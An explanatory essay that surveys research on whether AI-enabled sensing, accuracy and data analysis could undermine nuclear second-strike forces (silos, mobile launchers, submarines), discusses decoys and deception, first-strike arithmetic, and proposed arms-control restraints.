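Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that technology was weakening this capability. Their summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists the three ways states have protected their weapons: hardening them in silos and bunkers, concealing them, and keeping so many that some should survive.

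Silos have lost much of their protection. Lieber and Press calculated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about 90 per cent by 2017. If an attacker fired two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and their failures were independent, an average of about 166 silos would survive using the 1985 figure, compared with about two using the 2017 figure.

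In 1985, the attacker could not always send two warheads at the same target, because if the first missed, its explosion might wreck the second before it arrived. Ludvik explains that Lieber and Press expected modern warheads either to fail in flight or to land close enough to destroy the target. A second warhead could make up for a failure. Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads that explode high enough to produce little fallout, which would greatly reduce civilian deaths. Lieber and Press thought this might make a first strike easier for a leader to contemplate.

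An attacker still has to destroy the silos before the missiles are launched. A country can launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which protects them but leaves very little time to discover that the warning is false. Accurate weapons may therefore make relying on silos more dangerous, even if nobody attacks them.

### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. These launchers are easy to destroy but hard to find, so better search threatens them more than better accuracy does. Lieber and Press argued that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors were making mobile forces less safe, and they mapped how well such sensors could cover North Korea's roads. As Ludvik points out, they conceded in a footnote that the results did not apply directly to countries as big as Russia and China.

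A launcher that drives off at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it started when a warhead arrives 30 minutes later. If each nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, covering that area would take at least 45 of them. Attacking 100 launchers this way would take 4,500 warheads, nearly three times the 1,550 that the New START treaty let the United States deploy. If the warheads arrived in ten minutes, five per launcher might be enough.

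These figures leave out roads, mountains and the overlap between explosions, but they show why an attacker wants to follow a launcher continuously. MacDonald (2021), in a doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated doing this with radar satellites and found that it would take 50 or more, at a cost of a few hundred billion dollars. He also found several countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and concluded that such satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles seriously vulnerable. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, had also doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's missiles persistently, but he did not think their survival was guaranteed, given the size of the American arsenal.

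Pimpale thinks AI could make the cost manageable. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead could then afford radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors, while its rival still paid the old price for every new launcher. A tenfold reduction would bring the cost of MacDonald's system down to a few tens of billions of dollars, which a superpower could easily afford.

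That saving would not solve the problem of countermeasures. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and decoys that look and drive like launchers, neither of which needs advanced AI. If a country has 100 real launchers and 400 convincing decoys, an attacker who cannot tell them apart must track and destroy all 500. The country can keep changing the decoys to stay ahead of better software, and the attacker may not learn that the new ones worked until missiles are on their way.

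Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation made the fullest argument for the hider in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Lin (2025) explains its two main points in *More Data Is Not the Answer*. Sensors may supply false information, and no amount of extra data shows by itself which reports to distrust. As more reports are combined, the computing power needed can also grow faster than anyone can supply it, so the answer might arrive long after the launchers had moved.

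Lin adds that the second point applies to the worst cases. An approximate answer is often much easier to calculate, and it may be all a general needs. Missing a few tanks is acceptable in an attack on a tank battalion, but missing a few targets might not be in a disarming nuclear strike, so Geist's objection is stronger there than on an ordinary battlefield.

Geist also expects AI to help the side that hides. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) describes "fog-of-war machines" that combine faked images, false signals and radar deception. Lin points out that a defender knows his own launchers and can test tricks against them, while the attacker has to guess. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study that Geist co-wrote, Burdette and colleagues (2026) advise the US military to look for ways to use AI in deception.

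*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, takes the opposing view. It suggests that advanced AI might locate every mobile launcher and make the ocean "transparent". Leaders who feared this could be tempted to act before a rival acquired the capability. Winter-Levy thinks it very unlikely that a state could become sure enough to attack, but he takes seriously the danger that a country might suddenly become much better at interpreting data it already collects. Its rivals would see no new satellites or sensors, so they would not know they needed to respond.

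### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, which the ocean distorts and masks with noise. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. A navy could use AI to combine faint signs from sonar, changes in the Earth's magnetic field and radar images of a submarine's wake, but it would need a vast number of sensors, some of them in enemy-controlled waters.

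Pimpale is more optimistic about the search. He proposes using satellites with radar and lasers to find submarines, and underwater drones to follow them. The radar would detect wakes only in certain conditions, and the lasers would need clear weather and a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface. The drones would have to operate without help for long periods, which they cannot yet do well. Defenders could also confuse the drones by playing recordings of submarines.

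Submarines were not always safe during the Cold War. The United States was good at tracking Soviet ones from the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were noisier than American submarines and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Lieber and Press say that at times the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange of letters about Lieber and Press's 2017 article, includes the objection that they had no valid technical basis for doubting the safety of America's own submarines.

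This dispute is hard to settle because navies do not publish how often they find each other's submarines. Outsiders can mostly just compare the physics with past cases. Those cases suggest that a country with a few noisy submarines and a short coastline has more to fear than the United States. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one submarine could suffer enormous retaliation.

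### Why 90 per cent may not be enough

An attacker who destroys 90 of 100 launchers leaves ten, each with at least one nuclear missile. If he finds 90 but destroys only nine in ten of those, 19 survive. To eliminate all 100, he must find and destroy launchers at a much higher rate, as the table shows, assuming each launcher's chance of being destroyed is independent of the others'.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
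|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

In practice the chances would not be independent, because one good type of decoy might protect dozens of launchers and one stolen map might expose them all. The attacker could therefore be more likely to succeed completely than the table shows, but also more likely to miss half the force. He could not rehearse the whole attack to find out which was more likely.

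Strategists disagree about the value of destroying 90 of an enemy's 100 nuclear launchers. Many academics hold that ten nuclear explosions would be so terrible that destroying the other launchers would not be a meaningful victory. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been part of American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. In Schelling's problem, this disagreement affects how likely war must seem before striking first makes sense. If damage rises in proportion to the number of missiles, F is 10 and S is 100, so the threshold is 10 per cent. If ten explosions are nearly as bad as 100, F might be 90, which raises the threshold to 90 per cent.

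Missile defence could make damage limitation more attractive. If interceptors had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each of ten missiles, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all ten would be about 11 per cent. Missiles can also release decoys, and Lalwani expects the success rate to fall sharply when many missiles arrive at once. Winter-Levy cites an estimate that a system that might block North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

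A leader would therefore need extraordinary confidence to attack one of the largest arsenals. Small arsenals give much less protection, because destroying 90 per cent of ten launchers leaves only one. Ludvik expects regional powers to struggle most, since they may not be able to pay for enough launchers, decoys and submarines to keep up. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a study from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, describes the more hopeful view that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect.

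Operation Spiderweb does not settle whether losing safe dispersion makes escalation more likely. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recalls Russia's warning that conventional attacks on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Ukraine attacked Russia's bombers anyway, and no such response followed. But Russia's submarines and land-based missiles were untouched, so it had no reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate. A smaller country that lost ten of its 12 launchers might decide very differently.

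### Proposed restraints

Most proposals aim to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for the major nuclear powers to commit to this formally. It describes having a "human in the loop" as necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what the principle means or how to enforce it. The Irregular Warfare Center finds no shared definition of meaningful human control among the three powers that are adding AI to their nuclear systems. A president who has five minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is in the loop but may have no real chance to question it.

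States can also protect their own weapons. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller (2021) recommends considering both military and diplomatic ways to preserve a secure retaliatory force. Lalwani suggests checking nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, keeping lines of communication open and avoiding talk of AI as a decisive weapon. A country can do much of this without a rival's agreement.

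Lieber and Press warn that cutting nuclear arsenals leaves an attacker with fewer targets while its conventional weapons and sensors keep improving. Their argument applies best to states that already have small arsenals. If two countries each have thousands of warheads, cutting some of the accurate ones that threaten silos could make both safer.

Pimpale considers a treaty to limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He doubts that a country with a large lead would sign, because it would give up more than its rival. Perhaps the lagging country could threaten to sabotage the leader's AI projects, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call "mutual assured AI malfunction". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes this threat as their way of avoiding instability. But Pimpale warns that direct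 attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start wars.

A promise not to attack early-warning radars and satellites would burden states more evenly, since every nuclear power benefits when its rivals can tell that no missiles are coming. The promise would be easiest to keep if the protected sensors were used only for early warning. If a satellite that warns of nuclear attack also guided drones to an army's trucks, that army would still have a strong reason to attack it.
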